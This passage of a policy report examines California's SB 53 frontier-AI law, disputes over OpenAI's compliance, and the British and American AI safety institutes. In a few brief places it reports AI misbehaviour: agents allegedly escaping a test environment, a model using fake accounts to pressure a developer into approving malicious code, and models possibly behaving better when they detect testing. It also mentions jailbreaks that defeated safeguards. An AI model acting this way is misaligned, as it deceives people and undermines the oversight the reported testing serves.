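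The act provides for no inspections. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A Stanford Law School assessment, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), similarly concludes that the law secures "disclosure of intent", while catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

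The public also cannot see how many incidents companies have reported, because the act exempts those reports from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual summaries of the reports, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees.

### One binding text and one voluntary text

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and announced that its older and better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill, published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet both the California law and a European code of practice, and kept its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes that older framework as the foundation of its approach,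 with practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

Each company thus chose which of its two documents to offer as its framework under the law. The table compares their main clauses.

| Clause | Company | Binding text | Voluntary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Anthropic | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
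| Risks covered | OpenAI | Hacking; the same four kinds of weapon; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes hacking and biological and chemical weapons, but not loss of control, according to the Midas Project |
| Models covered | OpenAI | Those that meet the legal definitions, which use computing thresholds | OpenAI's own choice, with no computing threshold |
| What a high risk level requires | Anthropic | An "approach to mitigations", with none of them binding in Gallagher's reading | Safeguards that the company calls "required", though since February 2026 it only recommends some of the strongest to the industry |
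| What a high risk level requires | OpenAI | "Appropriate" measures, and no release if the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels" | Particular safeguards, including some against misalignment in a model rated high for hacking (OpenAI disputes when these apply) |
| Record of changes | Anthropic | A list of changes, with earlier texts withdrawn | A marked-up comparison for every revision since version 2.2 |

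The frameworks that companies must follow under California's law generally cover more kinds of risk than their voluntary policies, but require them to do less about those risks. In its list of commitments, Anthropic says its voluntary policy has thresholds that "map to required security and deployment mitigations", whereas its compliance framework "assesses" risks. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy.

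OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* firmly commits the company to test every covered model before release, document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, partly by "holistic judgment", and says only that it "may" consult outside experts. The three risk tiers for loss of control are "exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself, and OpenAI has defined no tiers for manipulation.

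Both companies give a reasonable explanation for keeping two documents. A voluntary policy can go beyond the law and change as the science does, and a company might remove ambitious clauses from it if a prosecutor could enforce every line. But a company can also drop the promises in a voluntary policy. Anthropic had written that the law ensured developers could not abandon their commitments "quietly later". Two months after the law took effect, the company openly dropped its promise to pause, which it had kept in its voluntary policy.

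SB 53 can still apply to voluntary policies. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document the statement concerns, so a company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could face a fine. The act also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The state could argue that a voluntary policy fits this definition, although nobody has tested the argument in court.

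### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance came five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cyber risk. OpenAI had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, treated the company's Preparedness Framework as binding. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group argued a high rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

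OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The two sides therefore disagreed about both what the rule required and what the model could do.

| Reading of the rule | If the model lacks long-range autonomy | If the model has it |
|---|---|---|
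| High cyber risk is enough (Midas Project) | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Both are necessary (OpenAI) | Not required | Safeguards required |

OpenAI complied only if it was right on both points. On the first, it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. But Gallagher notes that OpenAI wrote in that report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", and acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the rule was not ambiguous. So did Nathan Calvin, whose organisation, Encode, is one of three sponsors the California Legislature listed for SB 53.

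The second point is harder for an outsider to judge. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and internal experts' opinions, including those of its Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That result makes it harder to accept a confident claim that the newer model lacks long-range autonomy, although leading a ranking does not establish that a model can work alone for long periods.

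OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the release and explaining why, since the law lets a company amend its framework at any time. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to choose a plan, describe it honestly, and either follow it or change it.

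If the state had sued, OpenAI's good faith would have been only a partial defense. The act excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, which would probably cover OpenAI's claim that it was complying. But the act contains no such excuse for failing to follow the framework. A court would have had to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant, and its ruling would have guided every company with similar wording.

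### The missing risk tiers

By September, OpenAI had written a binding document to comply with the law, the Frontier Governance Framework, and the Midas Project accused it of ignoring that one too. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a tier under that framework. OpenAI had instead tested all three under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest level.

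OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, the tests satisfied both documents, however the company labeled the results.

The framework supports parts of each side's case. In it, OpenAI promised to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a risk, but it did not promise to publish a tier number for each model. Elsewhere it wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". There are no tiers for manipulation. For weapons and hacking, readers can roughly translate the tiers into the levels of the Preparedness Framework. The second weapons tier uses almost the same words as the "high" level, and the third hacking tier, like the "critical" level, describes a model that carries out advanced attacks by itself.

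Loss of control is a harder issue for OpenAI. The company wrote in its binding framework, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of such assessments and their results when it releases a model. If the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, as the Midas Project says, testing under that framework does not obviously meet this requirement. OpenAI may have assessed the risk and published the results under another heading, which would probably comply. It may also have assessed the risk and published nothing, which would break the publication rule, or not assessed it, which would break its own binding framework. The Attorney General could find out by demanding the assessment.

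The possible fine depends on how a court would count violations, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that it is legally unclear what constitutes one. The maximum would be $3 million if each release counted once, or $9 million if each missing tier counted in the three categories that have tiers. By comparison, Gallagher gives OpenAI's value earlier in the year as $730 billion.

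### What the state has done

California has taken OpenAI to court over the Hugging Face hack, not over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was looking into GPT-5.3-Codex. It announced a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department also said it was monitoring the industry's broader compliance with state law. Bonta said at the time that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

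California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, for weeks missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta called the hack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Wells's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer.

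The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice. The state is using the older laws to ask the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine when a company breaks its own framework. By early December, Bonta had announced no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers.

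### Whether the law rewards thin rules

The courts that Edelman studied gradually came to defer to employers' own procedures, but California's legislature accepted companies' own safety policies from the start. This gives companies an incentive to commit to little in those policies, since they can't break commitments they left out.

Suppose a developer makes ten firm promises, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being broken in a given year through haste or error. The chance that it breaks at least one is 40 per cent. A rival that qualifies all ten with "as appropriate" runs almost no legal risk, even if it takes less care. Fines alone give the first developer little reason to make its promises vaguer. It should expect to break one every two years on average, and at a maximum of $1 million per violation, that comes to at most $500,000 a year. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's annual revenue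 was approaching $20 billion in the spring, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A court's finding that a company broke a safety law could harm it far more than the fine, by damaging its reputation and exposing it to other lawsuits.

The two compliance frameworks match what this theory would predict but don't prove it, because OpenAI also had to satisfy European rules and nobody knows what either company would have written without SB 53. OpenAI's legally required framework also added tiers for loss of control, if the Midas Project is right that the Preparedness Framework has none. Those tiers gave the watchdog something specific to check in September.

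A company can also start with a strong rule and weaken it later. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64 per cent of the material changes, the company's own account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. That figure drops to 30 per cent if mentioning the general topic counts as disclosure. By the stricter test, companies failed to disclose 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu used an AI model for the first round of coding and counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, so the 75 per cent may be somewhat high.

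SB 53 allows companies to revise their safety frameworks. It allowed xAI, for instance, to delete its numerical limit on dishonesty in June 2026, six months after the law took effect. A company must explain why it changed its framework, but it does not have to list the changes. Zhu proposes requiring the list as well. Anthropic has published one for its compliance framework, but it withdrew the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list against them.

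Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the Trump White House on AI, sees the law's open wording as arguably a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead. Experience over the past three years supports his view. Anthropic's biology tests stopped giving clear results within about two years, so a legislature that had written them into law in 2023 would have been enforcing tests that their own developers no longer trusted. SB 53's one firm technical number, its computing threshold, has a similar weakness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. The act directs the state's Department of Technology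 to recommend each year whether to update such definitions.

But Ball's argument applies to technical standards, and the disputes over OpenAI did not arise only from a missing technical standard. A law could require a company to clarify an ambiguous rule before a release, state the result of every assessment it promised, and list each commitment it has weakened. These requirements would not become obsolete when a new model appeared. Gallagher also describes a middle course, proposed by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which a government sets the results it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out the technical methods.

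After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to require more than publication. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported in August that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and strengthen security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, but thought the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had raised the concern about small firms itself in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules.

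### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the basic design of SB 53 but gives companies less time to report incidents. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as in California. New York has also opened a register of the developers the law covers.

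Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could have determined whether the company assessed Astra for loss of control. Audits would help less where a company's own rules are undemanding. Gallagher expects that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably pass the company, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to meet.

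Developers now want Congress to build on these laws. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a national framework based on them, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". It appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill called the Great American AI Act and a White House executive order on AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

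The main disagreement is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2026 the White House recommended preempting state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level. Anthropic argues that Congress should preempt state laws only if it enacts rules at least as strong as the strictest measures the company has proposed, and only for the functions those rules cover.

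Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. In case Congress does override state laws, California's lawmakers wrote into SB 53 that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

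## The British and American AI safety institutes

California's law leaves companies to test their own models. In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced a safety institute to test frontier models and study their risks, so that developers would not be the only ones testing them. Both institutes relied on companies to give them access to models voluntarily. Britain now spends about eight times as much a year on its institute as the United States does, and the British institute has accomplished more, but in September 2026 a request from the White House kept British testers from getting the newest American models.

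### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

In 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, repeatedly promoted pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its public release. In June, he announced that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models and that the government would put £100 million into an expert task force (DailyAI, *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic*, 2023). In November, he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where he announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would jointly test new models for safety before release (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

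The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten company participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and says that they and the governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. It says that tests should take place before and after release. But it does not commit any company to hand over a model, or specify how early testing should start, what access testers should have or what should happen if they find a problem. A company could have refused every request from the British institute without contradicting the statement.

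Anyone who heard only the speech would reasonably have expected the institute to test every new model. The companies may have privately agreed to this, since those that reporters later asked about access did not deny having made an agreement. Nobody published the terms of any such agreement, so an outsider cannot show that a company broke them.

The statement included a cautious phrase, "developed within their countries", that later became important. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that models developed within their countries were tested externally, and planned to share the results, where this was safe, with countries where the models would be used. Most of the leading models come from American companies. Read strictly, the statement therefore means that the American government would arrange the tests of these models and share the results with the British government, although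 each government would remain responsible for protecting its own citizens. Sunak's speech did not suggest that the United States would take the lead.

### Two years of voluntary access

The UK government launched its institute with funding and announced a partnership with its American counterpart, but the institute was slower to get access to models. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their upcoming models, and that Anthropic had not let it test the models it released in March before their release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-deployment testing. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

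The difficulty was partly practical, since a company that shares an unreleased model risks leaks and delays, and several governments may want the same access. But these were reasons for the two sides to negotiate terms, which they had not done at Bletchley. The lack of company consent, rather than a lack of money, held the British institute back in these months.

The American institute did negotiate terms, signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 for skill in biology, hacking and software development, before the companies released them. The American institute also tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude, and in most cases these got round the safeguards built into the version it was given.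 The institutes published their findings only after each release and described the work as limited in time and resources. Still, this was the closest anyone had come to what Sunak had described a year earlier.

In August 2025, TIME confirmed that Google DeepMind had not given the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before the model's release that March. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating its international pledges. A month later, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that no rules required developers to share models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile building closer relationships with the testing bodies. In about a year and a half, Google had gone from the most cooperative of the large developers to the one under public attack, with no change in its legal duties. The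 British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

Voluntary access worked best for Britain in the spring of 2026. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April but kept it from the public because of its hacking skills, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. By then the companies had something to gain from cooperating, because the institute's staff could find flaws that their own staff had missed. But developers do not tell the institute how they train their best models, so its researchers mostly have to infer what a model might do from how it behaves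 in tests.

### Money, people and buildings

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100m for the task force in 2023; £360m in government backing by May 2026; £120m more announced in October 2026 | About $10m a year, or $30m in total since 2024 |
| Staff | About 100 in May 2026 | 20 to 30 in 2026 |
| Highest ordinary salary | £145,000 (about $195,000) in 2026 | $195,200 in 2025 |
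| Computing | Priority use of public AI supercomputers, promised in 2023 | Paid for from the same small budget as salaries |
| Legal basis, 2023 to 2026 | Part of the science and technology ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of the Commerce Department, with no statute of its own |
| Power to demand a model, 2023 to 2026 | None | None |

The American figures come mostly from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. It says that Singapore's institute ($39 million) and Canada's ($36 million) have each received more than the American one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American budget at about an eighth of Britain's, which implies about $80 million a year for the British institute, or roughly $800,000 per employee, compared with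 $400,000 at the American one. The comparison is rough because the British budget also pays for grants to outside researchers. But testing needs a lot of computing power, and the American institute has less to spend on it per employee.

For the 2025 budget year, the Biden administration requested nearly $48 million for the American institute, but Congress left it with about a fifth of that. The America First Policy Institute, a critic of Biden's AI policy, now recommends $50 million to $100 million a year. People on both sides of American politics have therefore proposed nearly five times the institute's current funding, or more.

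Pay is a less convincing explanation for the difference in size, because the top ordinary salaries at the two institutes are almost identical. Both are far below those in industry, where the median software engineer earns more than $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. Many of the British staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some of them call a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, and the company's value has since multiplied many times over. The American government also requires most officials to sell such shares, which the think tank lists among the reasons experts stay away. It also blames slow hiring, although agencies have had special authority to hire AI specialists quickly. The British institute's recruitment on similar pay suggests that the American one mainly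 lacked money for posts and reasons for experts to take them.

Poor facilities probably hindered the American institute, which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. In March 2024 the Washington Post reported that NIST's roofs leaked, black mould had driven some employees out of their offices, and researchers had slept in their laboratories to protect their work during power cuts. Some staff carried hard drives between buildings because the network could not send large files.

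The American institute's duties grew anyway. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave it six tasks in June 2025, and the White House's AI Action Plan added fifteen more that summer, according to a count by the America First Policy Institute. The tasks include testing American models for help with chemical and biological weapons, assessing Chinese models, writing security standards for data centres and helping to organise a hackathon. Some overlap, but with 20 to 30 employees the institute has about one person per task. Like the housing inspectors with 6,000 flats, its staff have an unfunded mandate and must decide which duties to neglect.

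### New names and narrower missions

In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented the change as a way to unleash AI and grow the economy, which Fortune likened to the speech that the American vice president, JD Vance, had just given in Paris.

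The institute's work has changed less than its new name suggests. It still tests whether AI can help with hacking and with chemical and biological weapons, and it still studies how AI manipulates people. In 2025 it published research on how well chatbots can shift political opinions. But it no longer claims to examine the ordinary harms of AI, such as unfair decisions about jobs or loans, which may affect more people than AI help with biological weapons does. Other British regulators have some responsibility for these ordinary harms, but they do not get early access to frontier models.

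In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". On paper, the new administration kept most of the testing programme, including tests for national security risks, as well as the voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick added the task of comparing American models with those of rival countries, and told the centre to "represent U.S. interests internationally" against unnecessary foreign regulation. A 2024 Biden memorandum had also asked the institute to test for discrimination and bias, but the America First Policy Institute, which opposes such work, says the centre never did any. By 2026 the centre had agreements with xAI as well as OpenAI.

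The centre's position grew less secure in 2026. It got a new director in April, but the administration fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. The centre stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House then renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

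In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an official who explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI. ABC News reported that by November White House officials had asked the centre's staff to report to them informally. Critics worried that the White House might soften or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

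Both sides could be right, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is softening its findings. The Associated Press compares it with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency also answers to an administration, but it publishes its results, so a buyer or a rival manufacturer can notice if a dangerous car gets a good score. The centre had always been short of money, but from spring 2026 its dependence on the government of the day held it back at least as much, because a bigger budget would not have given it a permanent director or let it publish.

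### Britain loses access for a month

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had for the first time left the British institute out of its pre-release tests. Thirteen days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British until American authorities had tested them.

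A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American and that the administration had followed the same policy for each new frontier model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before allies received the models. This worry is reasonable for models that can find flaws in software, because each extra user could leak them. But it does not clearly explain why the two governments could not have tested at the same time, as they did in 2024.

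The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had been invited that spring to help manage CAISI. He therefore had a role in both running the American testing body and deciding when its British counterpart could start work. Stan found no sign that a legal order backed the request, and Anthropic appears to have agreed to it voluntarily. But the government had blocked the company earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so Anthropic had some reason to feel obliged to comply.

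On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count 17 days without access, from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. For Anthropic the interruption lasted at least 32 days, counting from 9 September, by which time its decision on Mythos 5.1 was public. Developers now release models so often that a tester can miss several in a month, and a test that starts after release cannot prevent harm in the first weeks of use.

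In Pressman and Wildavsky's terms, a test in London had always needed one clearance, from the developer, and it now needed a second from Washington, over which British ministers had no vote. This change was not caused by a lack of money at the institute or a loss of interest among the companies in its help. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reversal, the British government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory to study biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for more tests, but it cannot guarantee the institute access to the models it wants to test.

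Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British testing firms meet a recognised standard and work on neglected subjects, such as verifying what an AI agent has done. They also think that a body from outside the two AI superpowers could mediate impartially between them. These are sensible uses of a skilled staff, and some would continue even if American companies stopped cooperating entirely. But none of them replaces examining dangerous models before release, which the institute was founded to do.

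### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of its parent ministry. The institute told The New York Times that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. In the spring of 2026, its attack team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such results to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the team.

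Finding a flaw improves safety only if the company repairs it, and there is no public count of repairs. In the clearest case, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. Combined with a known weakness, they could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on other weaknesses over the same months, and some led to changes in the product. CAISI found these two flaws after the product's release, so the case is better evidence for the value of outside testing than of early testing.

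It is harder to say whether the companies would have found the flaws themselves. They employ their own attack teams and have strong reasons to avoid a scandal, but they had already tested these products before the institutes found the flaws. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers some evidence of progress. The institute's experts needed minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but hours to defeat those of a model released about six months later. This is closer to measuring an outcome than counting flaws is. However, a determined attacker could still spend a few hours, and the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the institute.

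Tests have also become harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a British evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. The test revealed the kind of behaviour the institute looks for, but it also involved a developer who had never agreed to take part. Anthropic and the institute both judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. If the second explanation is right, a good result before release is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

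Neither institute can block the release of a model, whatever its tests find. The British institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it with companies and security agencies. It has had more influence on other governments. Australia, Canada, Japan and several others have set up similar bodies, and some of them use Inspect, the free testing software that the British institute wrote. The American centre has published less in 2026, but its earlier comparisons of Chinese and American models are among the few such tests by any government.

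### Policies that outlast their sponsors

A new president can rename an office, remove its staff or stop it from publishing without asking Congress, if no law prevents it. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay in Asterisk, argues that American AI policy has relied too much on a cooperative executive branch. It borrows the idea of graceful degradation from engineering, where a well-designed aeroplane can still land after one engine fails. By the same reasoning, people drafting a policy should assume that people who dislike it will one day run it.

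The essay's first example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill under which an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee may go to federal court. An unfriendly department could therefore delay a case for about six months at most. The essay acknowledges that the department could also rush out a bad decision on day 179, but the department would then have to defend that decision in public.

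The second example would spread technical expertise more widely in government. Congress had its own technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until it cut off their funding in 1995, and the essay proposes restoring something similar. It also proposes that the Federal Trade Commission lend technical staff to state attorneys general, who enforce laws like California's but mostly cannot evaluate a model themselves. According to the essay, the FTC proposal would pass only with a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress.

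The essay concedes that spreading authority slows down good administrations as well as bad ones, and that some states will write poor rules. Its own example also shows that an agency can still lose its funding. The Office of Technology Assessment was established by statute outside the executive branch, but Congress closed it by withholding the money. Putting the work in the Federal Trade Commission may not protect it either, since the president nominates the commission's members.

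In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the American centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation doesn't provide the money, so Congress would still have to vote separately on the centre's funding each year. A statute would limit presidents of either party, and the America First Policy Institute also wants one, though for a reason nearly opposite to the essay's. It fears that a future Democratic administration would load the centre with work on diversity.

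Britain's experience complicates the argument for statutes. Its institute has no statute, yet it has outlasted Sunak's government and Keir Starmer's and received more money under Andy Burnham's. Support from both main parties has so far given it the protection that the essay proposes to secure by law, though no British government has yet been hostile to it. A British law could also give the institute the power to demand models, which it has never had. But the US government could still tell an American company to refuse, and the company would then have to disobey one of the two governments or keep the model out of Britain.

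## Presidential orders on AI inside US federal agencies

The safety institutes could test only the models that companies agreed to hand over. A president has more power over federal agencies, which must by law carry out executive orders, a president's written instructions to the executive branch. President Trump signed two such orders on AI, in 2019 and 2020, and Congress passed a law on the same subject. In late 2022, researchers at Stanford University could confirm that the government had carried out only about a quarter of what the orders and the law required.

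Executive Order 13859, from February 2019, promoted AI research and directed agencies to plan how they would regulate AI in the industries they oversee. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set nine principles for the government's own use of AI and required most agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. The AI in Government Act of 2020 called for guidance on buying and using AI and for a new job category for federal AI specialists.

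### Forty-five requirements

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, went through the three texts line by line and listed everything that somebody "shall" do, such as publish a report or review a policy. They found 45 requirements whose deadlines, if any, had passed. For each one, they recorded who was responsible and any deadline, then searched in the autumn of 2022 for public evidence that the work had been done.

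They counted a task with a deadline as implemented if somebody had completed it, even years late. For a task with no deadline, they required public information that strongly suggested agencies were doing it. They counted a task as not implemented if a required result had not appeared by its deadline, or if the evidence strongly suggested that nobody had done it. When nobody had to report on a task publicly, or the reports were unclear, they marked it unknown.

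| | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By law** | | | | |
| Executive Order 13859 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **By type of task** | | | | |
| Task with a deadline | 7 | 12 | 7 | 26 |
| Definite task with no deadline | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Continuing duty, such as to "consider" something | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
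| **All requirements** | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

The paper's main finding is that fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements could be verified, but the counts in its appendix give 27 per cent. The main text also lists 11 implemented requirements instead of 12, and two column headings in its summary table are swapped. The share that could be verified is almost the same for all three types of task. However, a duty to "consider" something can never be overdue, so all seven clear failures were requirements with deadlines.

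The government missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, partly because some tasks depended on others. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which runs the president's budget and supervises the agencies, had to issue guidance by October 2021, and agencies had to publish compliance plans by April 2022. OMB did not issue the guidance until March 2024, so the agencies had no guidance to base their plans on in 2022. The Office of Personnel Management had to create a new job category by July 2022. It had still not done so in May 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, which updates its audits as agencies respond.

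### Not done, or not shown to be done

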